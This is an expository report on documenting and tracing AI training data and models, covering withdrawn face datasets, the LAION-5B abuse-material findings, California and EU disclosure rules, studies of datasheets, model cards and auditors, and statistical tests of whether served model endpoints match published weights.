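In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) followed three datasets of faces and people (DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Labeled Faces in the Wild) through about 1,000 papers that cited them. Duke University researchers had made DukeMTMC from campus surveillance video, and Microsoft had compiled MS-Celeb-1M from online photographs of public figures and others. Both institutions withdrew their datasets in 2019 after public criticism.

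Researchers kept using both datasets after they were withdrawn. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) summarizes findings that the datasets remained widely available on file-sharing sites and inside derivatives, which are new datasets made from the old ones, and that researchers used them hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, some of the original datasets came with warnings about their limits, but the derivatives omitted them. A developer who downloaded a derivative might never have learned that the original had been withdrawn.

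It is hard to tell whether developers have stopped using a withdrawn dataset. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) looked for software projects that still used seven such datasets. In December 2022 it found four that used MS-Celeb-1M, whereas an earlier count had found 21 on GitHub. Developers may have abandoned the dataset, but the drop may also reflect the search method. Searching GitHub for the datasets' names found no machine learning systems, and the four projects turned up only through Google. Both searches would have missed a project that used the data under another name.

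Withdrawing a dataset also removes evidence. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) opposes withdrawal as a general remedy because it prevents other researchers from examining the data and leaves the problems in it unsolved. For tracing, the best course would be to stop distributing the files but keep a public notice, a list of known derivatives and a way to check whether an item was in the original dataset.

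### The LAION-5B case

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of billions of images on the web. Each row had a link to an image rather than the image itself, along with the caption found with it and some software-generated scores, including an estimate of how likely the image was to be unsafe. Anyone who wanted to train a model downloaded the images from the links. *Multimodal datasets*, which examined a smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, had criticized how LAION released it but acknowledged that large organizations had previously kept datasets of that size private.

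*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory in December 2023, describes a search of the index for images of child sexual abuse. Thiel selected rows with high scores for unsafe content and submitted their links to a service that compares images with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. He also searched for entries similar to the matches. A Canadian child protection organization helped verify the results, so the researchers did not have to view the images themselves. They identified thousands of suspect entries, and outside experts confirmed many of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprints only detect images that someone has already reported.

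The index made this detection possible. LAION's written documentation warned that it had not curated the data and that users might find disturbing content, but nobody could use that warning to identify which rows to remove. The unsafe-content scores are arguably documentation too, though of a different kind from a datasheet. Software had attached a score to each row, so people could use the scores to decide where to search.

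The index did not show which models had used the data, so that information had to come from developers. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator that anyone could download, listed the English part of LAION-5B and subsets of it as training data. Developers of other models had also disclosed using LAION data. Without such disclosures, the Stanford findings would have described a contaminated dataset with no confirmed users. Outsiders still could not tell whether a company that kept its image sources secret had used the data.

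The trace also had limited precision. An outsider could say at most that a model had probably been trained on a given image. A row in the index shows that a developer could have downloaded the image, but the link may have been dead when the developer tried it, or the developer's filters may have removed the image. Stable Diffusion 2.0, for example, used a version of the data with much stricter filtering of unsafe images.

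LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023. In 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, after removing known links to such material with help from child protection organizations that maintain lists of it. People who held old copies or derivatives could compare them with the new index and delete the same entries. This addressed the problem that had kept the face datasets in circulation, although nobody could force holders to delete the entries.

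Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained. Thiel had recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. The company Runway removed version 1.5 from its Hugging Face page in August 2024, describing this as a planned retirement of old research models, but other people had already uploaded copies.

### Where the link from data to model breaks

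The LAION trace worked because the dataset had one well-known name, a public list of its contents and at least one major user that disclosed using it, but in most traces at least one of these is missing.

The simplest problem is that a renamed or repackaged copy of a dataset may contain nothing that identifies the original. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can identify an exact copy, but Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, point out that even a minor change to the text produces a different hash. Cropping images or removing duplicates would also change the hash.

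Training data is harder to trace when it mixes many datasets. The 44 collections in the Data Provenance audit contained 1,858 datasets, an average of 42 each, so a card that names only the collection leaves about 42 candidates. A developer may also combine several such collections with web pages and books, then filter the result. Developers can weight some examples more than others during training, as Shen and colleagues note, so even a full list of sources would not show how much each one affected the model.

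Synthetic data, which developers generate with other models, can carry a fault from one company's model to another's. If model A makes systematic errors and its outputs are used to train model B, B may learn those errors even if the two models share no original training data. The investigator then has to identify A and start again with A's data. Developers have a reason to be vague about which models generated their data, because some providers, including OpenAI according to Shen and colleagues, forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models.

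Trade secrecy can block a trace that would otherwise be easy. A company may know which files it used but disclose only that they included "publicly available" data. Outsiders can rarely identify those files from the model itself, since a model can memorize a passage without readily reproducing it. The same text may also appear in several datasets, so a reproduced passage does not show which one the developer used.

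*AIBoMGen* (2026) proposes that the training platform record the data and steps automatically instead of having developers write them down later. Shen and colleagues list a stricter approach as a research direction. A developer would commit to a dataset before training by publishing a code derived from it, then prove mathematically that every training step used only that data. Either approach would make records harder to falsify, but neither would reveal faults in the data or lead a company to publish its records.

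### Searching training data for the source of an output

If the complete training data is available, an investigator can search it directly. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMoTrace, which does this for the institute's OLMo language models. It finds passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training text and keeps the longer and more unusual ones. It then retrieves the documents containing those passages and ranks them by relevance to the answer. The user sees the matching words highlighted next to the documents, usually within seconds.

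A user who gets a false statement from a model might find a web page in its training data with the same sentence and see where the error could have come from. Tracing an error this way requires the complete text from every stage of training, a searchable index of it, and a developer willing to show the documents to the public. Ai2 publishes its training data, but the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not, so outsiders cannot build a tool for this for those models.

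A match between a model's output and a training document does not prove that the document caused the output. The same phrase may appear in thousands of documents, or the model may have produced it from general patterns. Ai2 itself cautions against reading the results as proof of cause. The tool is more useful for finding documents to investigate than for assigning blame.

The lack of a match proves even less. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models completed passages word for word although the training data did not contain them, apparently by stitching fragments together. A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases, translations and spelling variants. In a copyright suit against OpenAI, for example, a judge allowed the plaintiffs to inspect training data. An inspector who searched only for exact strings could overlook a work that the company had used in altered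 form.

Other methods estimate influence by asking how a model's output would change if a given example had not been in its training data. They usually require the model's weights as well as the data. Shen and colleagues suggest using such methods to test whether a developer left a dataset out of its disclosure, but the tester must already know which dataset to suspect. Data owners can prepare for such tests by planting canaries, unique strings whose later appearance in a model's behavior would reveal that the developer had used the data. Making canaries that survive filtering remains difficult.

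No disclosure law requires developers to provide the inputs for these methods. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reviews disclosure laws and proposals and finds none that would require model weights or any measure of a work's influence on outputs. The most demanding proposal it describes, from a European Parliament report, would require developers to itemize every copyrighted work they used.

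### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers 12 categories, including sources, personal information, copyrighted material and synthetic data. An early version of the bill required "a description", but legislators weakened the wording after industry objections, according to Shen and colleagues. Legislators also limited the duty to the original developer of a system, even if another company later modifies it. The summary may therefore omit the data that caused a fault in a product built on a modified model.

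Most of the large companies have published a statement, and Shen and colleagues found ones from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google's is brief and covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. It acknowledges that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some include personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed and gives some information on how the company acquired and processed data. OpenAI's is short, although the law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that it touches on all 12 categories. It names types of source, such as public internet data and licensed data, but not in enough detail for anyone to find a dataset. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) also describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and generalized.

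*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who suspects that xAI's Grok was trained on her drawings. A summary of the training data might give her a data source and a collection period to check, but California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Even without such a list, the source and period would help her a good deal if the developer named a particular dataset.

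Enforcement is uncertain because the law designates no agency to enforce it and has no provisions on audits. Shen and colleagues expect the state attorney general to rely on California's unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They contrast this with the EU AI Act, which allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching its transparency provisions.

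xAI has challenged the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal judge declined in March 2026 to block the law temporarily, and the appeals court heard the case on November 18. As of November 28 it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. California argues that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

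### The EU's summaries of training content

The European Union asks for more. Developers must use a template from the European Commission's AI Office for the training summary that the AI Act requires. They have until August 2027 to do so for models that were on the market before August 2025. The template has separate parts for public datasets, licensed or other private data, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data. It accepts broad size ranges, although the advocacy group Open Future wanted precise figures (*A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*).

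At first, large developers rarely published public summaries of their training content. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found only brief descriptions of the data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summary from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in a January 2026 search, but it did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

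Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 questions. One evaluator scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and a second checked the work. They weighted the questions by importance and averaged the results into separate grades for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft wrote that it follows "all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information" where it should have said whether it had trained the model on public data.

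A high grade does not always mean that the data can be traced. Bria AI scored 87% and 95% for an image model trained only on licensed material, about which the template asks relatively little. The summary for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 also scored well, but it gave no details of the earlier model from which SmolLM3 was adapted. Because that earlier model probably predated the rule, the evaluators did not deduct points, but an investigator would still be missing part of SmolLM3's history.

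Summaries had become much more common by the time enforcement began in August 2026. On August 7, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which reported 39 summaries and 20 models that seemed to lack one. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries and 46 missing. The share with a summary has barely changed, from 66% (39 of 59) to 63% (80 of 126), because developers keep releasing models. These rates are rough because one summary can cover several models and the lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary.

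| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models apparently without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |
| Writer | 0 | – | – | 2 |

IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 transparency index by Wan and colleagues, but the lab found no summary for any of their models on its list. They may have published summaries where the lab did not look. The lab found several companies' summaries only after following a series of links, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

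The gaps in the summaries hinder tracing more than the grades suggest. The template asks developers to list the websites they crawled, but in August the lab found that none had done so. Most said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in dated editions, but did not say which edition. Knowing the edition would let an outsider check whether a page was in the source data, though not whether the developer later filtered it out. Google covered whole families of models with a single document, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries that often showed important differences between related models. An investigator cannot tell from a family-wide summary which data went into the version that failed.

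Some of this may improve under regulatory pressure. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but its later tally also includes ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24. The lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the Office is investigating compliance with the summary rule.

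### Why developers say little

Companies most often cite trade secrets. In its complaint, xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would show competitors how it trains its models. This claim is plausible for the exact proportions of the data but not for the edition of Common Crawl a company used, which is free to everyone.

Lawsuits also give AI developers a reason to be vague about their training data. Copyright owners have sued many developers, and a precise disclosure could serve as evidence. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may rationally prefer a small penalty for a vague summary to a large claim under copyright or privacy law. Orr (2026) agrees in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that litigation has rewarded opacity. A record meant to help people enforce their rights is likely to be vaguest about the data they would sue over, unless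 the penalty for vagueness exceeds the cost of the lawsuits.

Blankvoort and colleagues recount that Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were still working out what the EU required. Uncertainty about the rules was a plausible explanation when the form was new, but it is less persuasive now that small open projects with far fewer lawyers have completed it well.

xAI also objects that California never explained how the summaries would help consumers. Shen and colleagues, who support transparency, largely share this criticism. They distinguish describing a dataset from giving people access to it, and argue that someone who wants to know whether a model used her work or personal data needs the second. The least intrusive kind of access would be a service that answers yes or no when a person submits a document. No current law requires one. A company could offer it without publishing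 its datasets, although somebody with access to the data would have to check that the answers were true, and the service would need to recognize altered copies.

Orr wants developers to explain why they chose their data and how they processed it, because a list of contents does not show the decisions behind it. Such explanations would help establish who was responsible for including harmful material, but only if investigators can find out which dataset the company used.

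## Whether developers and auditors use the documentation

Counts of missing information show what a reader could not find in a card or summary, but not whether anyone looked for it. Researchers have studied whether people look by running experiments with model developers and interviewing model auditors.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

In a doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it. Each got a sample of 171 photographs of faces and a description of a job for a jewelry chain, which wanted software to detect faces in its stores, recognize repeat offenders and spot suspicious behavior.

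Boyd had built several problems into the task. About 89% of the photographs appeared to show white people and 71% showed men, so a model trained on them would probably recognize women and people who aren't white less accurately. The people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use of their faces. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. All participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while Boyd recorded their screens, then answered questions that gradually focused more on ethics.

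| When the participant first raised an ethical problem | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without one (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before a direct question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

The difference between 7 of 11 and 4 of 12 is in the expected direction but could be luck. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favor about 15% of the time.

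The recordings are more persuasive than the totals. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. One participant skipped parts of it as irrelevant, then became uneasy on reading that nobody had analyzed how the dataset's use might affect the people in it. Ten of the 11 participants opened the datasheet without encouragement, though Boyd had worried that they would ignore it. Three complained about its length and set it aside, then came back when they had questions about the data.

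Another participant took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had already raised the concerns about the data. This person still read critically and examined the problems for longer than anyone else in the study, but a less careful reader might have made the same assumption and looked no further.

The experiment shows how a candid datasheet can help a reader who has set aside time for it. Boyd wrote the datasheet, which acknowledged that the source of the photographs was heavily white and male and that the subjects might not have consented. It disclosed part of what participants were supposed to notice. An investigator, however, is often looking for a fault that the makers did not know about or did not mention. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

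Many participants raised concerns about privacy and consent, but only two considered acting on them.

### Detailed cards and downloads

Liang and colleagues, who had found many Hugging Face model cards thin, also tested what happens when a popular model gets a better card. From the 5,000 most downloaded models, they chose 42 that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write.

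They uploaded 26 of the cards in the week of November 7, 2022, and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. The estimated effect of the cards is the change in the first group minus the change in the second, which removes any trend that affected all the models.

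In the larger batch, downloads rose 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the cards made no visible difference. In the smaller batch, downloads rose 29.0%, with a 95% range of 10.6% to 47.5%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But Thanksgiving fell on November 24, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. The two results remain hard to reconcile. The smaller batch had only 16 models, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the rise.

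Even a consistent rise in downloads would be weak evidence that cards help people find failures, because people can download a model without reading its card, and a card that disclosed a serious flaw ought to reduce downloads. Extra downloads also make a forward trace harder, since they can lead to more deployments for an investigator to find. The more useful result for tracing may be that an employee of the hosting site could write a reasonable card in well under an hour.

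### A tool that prompts the writer

Bhat and colleagues built DocML to help developers write better model cards while they are still building the model. The tool works inside JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write code and notes together in a notebook. It shows the standard sections of a model card beside the code, explains each one, links to good examples and warns the writer about empty sections. Writers can also link a section of the card to the code it describes.

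Sixteen people with experience of such notebooks took part in a one-hour study, eight with the tool and eight without. They had to choose one of two models and complete its card, then build a new model from the same dataset and update the card. Three of the eight people with the tool, and none of those without it, wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race and ethnicity.

This result is also fragile. If three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, all three would end up in the tool group by chance one time in ten. A technical fault also kept one of the three from getting the tool until the end of the second task. Bhat and colleagues had told both groups about the model card proposal beforehand, so the study could not test how well the prompts work on people who have forgotten it or never heard of it.

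This experiment came closest of the three to measuring whether people find faults. The researchers put three errors into the card they handed out, so it disagreed with the notebook about the software library, the model's settings and a feature of the dataset. They did not tell participants about the errors, but encouraged them to improve the documentation's accuracy.

| | With DocML | Without DocML |
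|---|---|---|
| People who corrected one error | 7 | 6 |
| People who corrected two | 1 | 2 |
| People who corrected all three | 0 | 0 |
| Errors corrected, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

The person in the tool group who corrected two errors had worked almost entirely without the tool, so there is no sign that it helps people find errors already in a card. The 16 participants left 29 of the 48 errors in place, although they had the code in front of them. Some may have noticed an error and run out of time to fix it. But an outside investigator usually has only the card, and so could not check it against the code.

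DocML did help people avoid creating new inconsistencies. In the first task, six of the eight people without it corrected the card but not the notes in the notebook, so the two no longer matched. Six of the eight people with the tool kept them consistent. The links also made the code easier to check. People without them scrolled through the notebook, in one case several times, looking for the code that a section described. Such links could help an internal auditor confirm that a card is accurate, if the auditor can see the code.

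### Who writes the documents and why they go stale

Bhat and colleagues cite an interview study of 45 practitioners from 28 organizations, which found that documentation was one of the biggest challenges in building and deploying machine learning systems. The practitioners complained mainly that documents were incomplete or out of date. The documentation of public datasets was "never sufficient" for the teams building models from them, and when a model was undocumented, knowledge of the main decisions behind it was lost. These gaps matter because, as Gebru and colleagues point out, many developers look first at the data when a model performs badly or shows bias, but find it hard to identify the source of the problem.

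Data scientists usually write the documentation, but they may be poorly placed to write all of it. They know how they trained the model, but in many projects they seldom talk to the teams that put it into products. Hugging Face's own research, cited by Liang and colleagues, found that writers had the most trouble with the sections on uses and limitations. Bhat and colleagues conclude that data scientists should not write model cards alone, and that the card should be a document shared by the people who build a model and those who use it.

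Developers' experience of writing documentation varies widely. Four of the 16 participants in the DocML study had never written documentation for a model's users, although all had shared a model with other people. One had documented every model they had built. Developers don't always write their own model cards. Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the cards that Bhat and colleagues examined, on behalf of the models' creators. Software can also fill in sections, and Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental impact sections came from templates in model-building tools.

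Documentation goes stale because developers keep changing models, often as new data arrives, and updating the model card is a separate task that competes with releasing the product. Bhat and colleagues consider documentation an afterthought for most teams. A tool that only makes writing easier may not change this. Google released a Model Card Toolkit in 2020, but when Bhat and colleagues searched GitHub, they found only one project that contained an actual card made with it.

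Legal risk discourages developers from giving details of their training data, and it can also discourage them from looking for faults. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) interviewed ten leading figures in AI auditing. Several said companies avoid auditing their systems because they think ignorance protects them. An internal auditor at a social media company explained that a company that investigates its data and finds a problem then has to fix it. The same reasoning would discourage a developer from listing known faults in a card, though the interviewees were talking about audits.

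### What auditors ask for

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also surveyed 152 people in or around the field, of whom 56 had helped audit an AI system. These auditors included employees of the companies they audited, contractors, and independent journalists, researchers and campaigners. Forty-three auditors reported their unmet needs. The last column of the table adds the most that a card, datasheet or inventory entry could normally offer in place of what they needed.

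| What the auditor needs | Auditors lacking it, out of 43 | What a published record could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm after release | 18 | An address for complaints, perhaps a list of known faults |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 17 | A description of the kind of output |
| People who have dealt with the system | 15 | The groups it is intended for |
| Its technical inputs | 15 | The sources and general features of the data |
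| The people who built or deployed it | 10 | A name or contact address |

The survey's list had no item for published documents, so it does not show how auditors rank them. Its "documentation" item refers to the auditor's ability to write an internal report. Still, the answers suggest that the problem is mostly access. None of the companies' own auditors said they lacked access to data or technical details, but 58% of contractors and half of the independent auditors did. These groups had at most 12, 16 and 11 members, so the percentages are imprecise.

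Eighteen auditors wanted reports of harm that they could not obtain, but about a third of those asked either did not know about such reporting or did not include it in their audits. Only 7% followed a standardized framework, so most auditors have no set step for consulting a model card.

Two audits of companies that screen job candidates used different kinds of evidence. Two academics working as contractors for pymetrics examined the company's code and tested how it performed on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue by assessing the company's documentation and interviewing people inside and outside it. Documents can therefore be a main source of evidence in an audit, at least when the auditor can also question people, but examining the code allowed a more direct check of what the system did.

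### When documents come into an audit

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people at 24 organizations, including technology companies, universities, newsrooms and government agencies. They recruited most participants through their own professional networks. The interviews give a better idea of when documents are useful in an audit.

Auditors use inventories and registers at the start, when choosing what to examine. An outsider may not know which organizations use AI, and Ojewale and colleagues list a public database of systems used in the United States among the tools for finding targets. Several participants wanted companies to be required to disclose their systems, including model versions, intended uses and users, and the results of earlier audits.

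After choosing a system, auditors read its documentation and ask for whatever is missing. Participants reported spending a lot of time on this. Developers often left out details such as the model version, the origin of the data and how they had sampled it. A university researcher said they often could not find anyone to contact. Publishing an accurate version number and a working contact address would take little effort and would shorten this stage.

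Auditors then need evidence of how the system behaves, and participants often mentioned getting it as one of their main difficulties. Some companies offer controlled access through their own interfaces, but they can charge for it, restrict it or withdraw it. Reviewers often require auditors to say in advance what they are looking for, which gives the company a chance to prepare. One auditor from a nonprofit complained that companies mostly give access to people likely to praise the technology.

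Ojewale and colleagues also collected 390 tools for auditing AI. Nearly half, including model cards and checklists, help people set standards or assess themselves against them. Only about a dozen give auditors controlled access to models or data, and companies built most of those. These counts don't measure how often anyone uses the tools, but they suggest that developers have put far more effort into setting standards than into letting outsiders check whether they are met.

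Independent auditors often collect data themselves. They scrape a website's public pages, set up test accounts or ask users to donate their data. A journalist argued that this is often more revealing than inside access, because the outputs are what affect people. Scraping programs break frequently and may violate a website's terms of service, which under US law can carry a risk of prosecution. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

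Auditors who do get the data still have to understand it. A government auditor said that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which of them could sensibly be joined. A good datasheet would answer many of those questions. The auditor's account is the strongest evidence in the interviews that access does not replace documentation.

The version also matters at the end of the audit. A participant from a large technology company worried that if a model was changed after its evaluation was published, outsiders would be analyzing a different version from the one the evaluation described.

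### Auditors under New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a test case for what auditors need when the law defines their task. Few employers have posted the audits it requires. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) sent 42 invitations and spoke to 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some firms that had published audits declined. The 17 people took part in 15 interviews, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization involved in the study.

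The audit consists mainly of a calculation. For each sex and racial group, the auditor finds the selection rate, which is the share of people whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate for the most-selected group. Suppose that a tool advances 60 of 200 women and 80 of 200 men. The rates are 30% and 40%, so

impact ratio for women = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

A ratio below 0.8 may attract attention from US employment regulators, but the city's law sets no minimum and does not require employers to stop using a tool that scores badly.

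An auditor of a hiring tool needs records of who applied and how the tool treated them. No model card could supply these results, because they depend on who applied to a particular employer and on the score the employer required. A vendor could publish results for its test data, but an employer with different applicants might get very different results from the same model.

Groves and colleagues found that auditors faced "enormous practical and cultural challenges" in getting data from employers and vendors. The law makes this harder by placing the duty on the employer, even though another company often builds the tool. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors have to negotiate for evidence with companies that may not want a bad result.

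Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), of the auditing firm Eticas, describe similar trouble in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list data requirements and data reliability among the main problems they met while building software to carry out these audits. Eticas has a commercial interest in the subject, but their account fits what Groves and colleagues heard from other auditors.

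A model card would not be enough to determine whether an audit is necessary. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment, which depends, like the federal "principal basis" test, on how people use the output. Groves and colleagues note that two employers using the same model from the same vendor can therefore reach different conclusions about whether the law applies.

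The audit reports are also documentation that other people can use. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the published reports as a group to draw lessons for similar laws. A rejected applicant can read an employer's report too, but it contains rates for whole groups, so the applicant cannot learn from it what the tool did with their application.

### Poor documents or missing access

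Published documents may be too poor to use, which would explain their limited role. Some practitioners found them incomplete and out of date, and some auditors could not find a version number. Boyd's experiment also supports this explanation, because nearly everyone who was offered a good datasheet read it. People who have learned to expect little from documentation may reasonably stop looking for it.

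The other explanation is that an audit needs access that no document can replace. This is the better explanation for the step where an auditor establishes that a fault occurred. In the hypothetical case of the benefits claimant whose medical summary omitted a diagnosis, a perfect model card might warn that the model drops details from long files. To show that this happened to her, an investigator would still need the file that went into the system and the summary that came out. Similarly, a better model card would not give a New York auditor the selection rates.

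Poor documentation slows auditors down both before and after they get access. An investigator has to know which system to ask about, whom to ask and what the data means, and a record could contain all of this. Documentation matters most to people such as applicants and journalists, who may have only what the company publishes, whereas a company's own auditors can ask a colleague. Even with access, auditors may not bring about change. In a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 80% of auditors had recommended changes that nobody made.

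Researchers could measure how much each problem matters by planting a fault in a system and asking four groups of auditors to find it: one with good documents, one with access to the system's records, one with both and one with neither. The three experiments on documentation measured whether people noticed ethical problems, downloaded models or improved a card, so they provide little evidence of how much faster an auditor with a good card would find a fault.

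### What writing does for the writer

Defenders of documentation can reply that finding faults later is only part of its purpose. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the usual argument that creating a datasheet should help its makers anticipate ethical problems. If so, a datasheet could be worth writing even if no auditor ever read it.

There is little direct evidence for this. Boyd studied people who read a datasheet rather than people who wrote one. The DocML study did observe writers, but only three considered ethics when the tool prompted them to, compared with none otherwise.

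Boyd's interviews offer some indirect support. Of the 12 participants who had not mentioned an ethical problem while working, 11 named one after the interviewer began asking questions. They evidently knew enough to see a problem but had not treated looking for one as part of the job. The writer of a datasheet answers similar questions, although someone filling in a form alone can more easily give an empty answer than someone facing an interviewer. Boyd suggests asking at irregular intervals, since people might eventually answer a routine question with a habitual "no".

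Discovering a fault while writing the card does not necessarily help with tracing. The developer may fix the fault before release, which is the best outcome for users but leaves little for an investigator to read. If the developer cannot fix it, they may leave it out of the published card. Companies might get more honest answers by keeping a full version private and publishing a shorter one, but outside investigators would then need legal powers or the company's cooperation to learn what the developer had noticed.

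## Tests of whether the model being served matches its record

Even if a model card accurately describes the model a developer released, the model answering a user's requests may differ from it. Most customers reach a model through an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves it. They send a request with the model's name and get text back, without seeing whether the provider is running a quantized copy, an altered copy or a different model. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes model names at such endpoints as claims rather than proof of what is running.

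The problem is greatest for models with published weights, because many companies serve the same one and few users can run the largest themselves. The deployment guide for one such model, Kimi K2, calls for at least 16 high-end processors in one common setup, according to *Ventor-QTest*. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that providers of the same model also differ in quantization, safety filters and how much text they accept. Developers usually serve closed models such as GPT themselves, but resellers offer them too.

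### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test that needs only text. The tester chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from the endpoint. The tester then collects as many from a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own computer with the same settings. The next step is to measure the distance between the two sets of answers, using a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

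MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 × E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two different answers the reference gives to the same prompt, and s and s′ are two the endpoint gives. The function k scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all pairs. Gao and colleagues' preferred k counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). The first two terms measure how similar each source's answers are to one another, and the third measures how similar the reference's answers are to the endpoint's. If both run the same model, the MMD should be close to zero.

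Suppose that the only prompt asks for a color, and that k is 1 if two answers are the same word and 0 otherwise. The reference answers blue, blue, blue and red. The endpoint answers green, green, green and blue. Within each group, three of the six pairs match, so the first two terms are 0.5 each. Three of the 16 pairs across the groups match, or 0.1875. Then

MMD = 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625.

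To see whether chance could explain this distance, the tester removes the labels, divides the eight answers into two new groups of four and calculates the MMD again. There are 70 ways to do this, and ten of them give a distance of at least 0.625. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least this large if both sources were the same. Here it is 10/70, or about 0.14, which is too high to justify an accusation. With eight answers from each source in the same proportions, the p-value falls to about 0.014. For larger samples, software tries a random selection of the possible divisions.

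In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-made) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from Meta's weights at both of the standard precisions. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the outputs of one differed from the genuine Llama's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, though the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.

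### False alarms from hidden prompts

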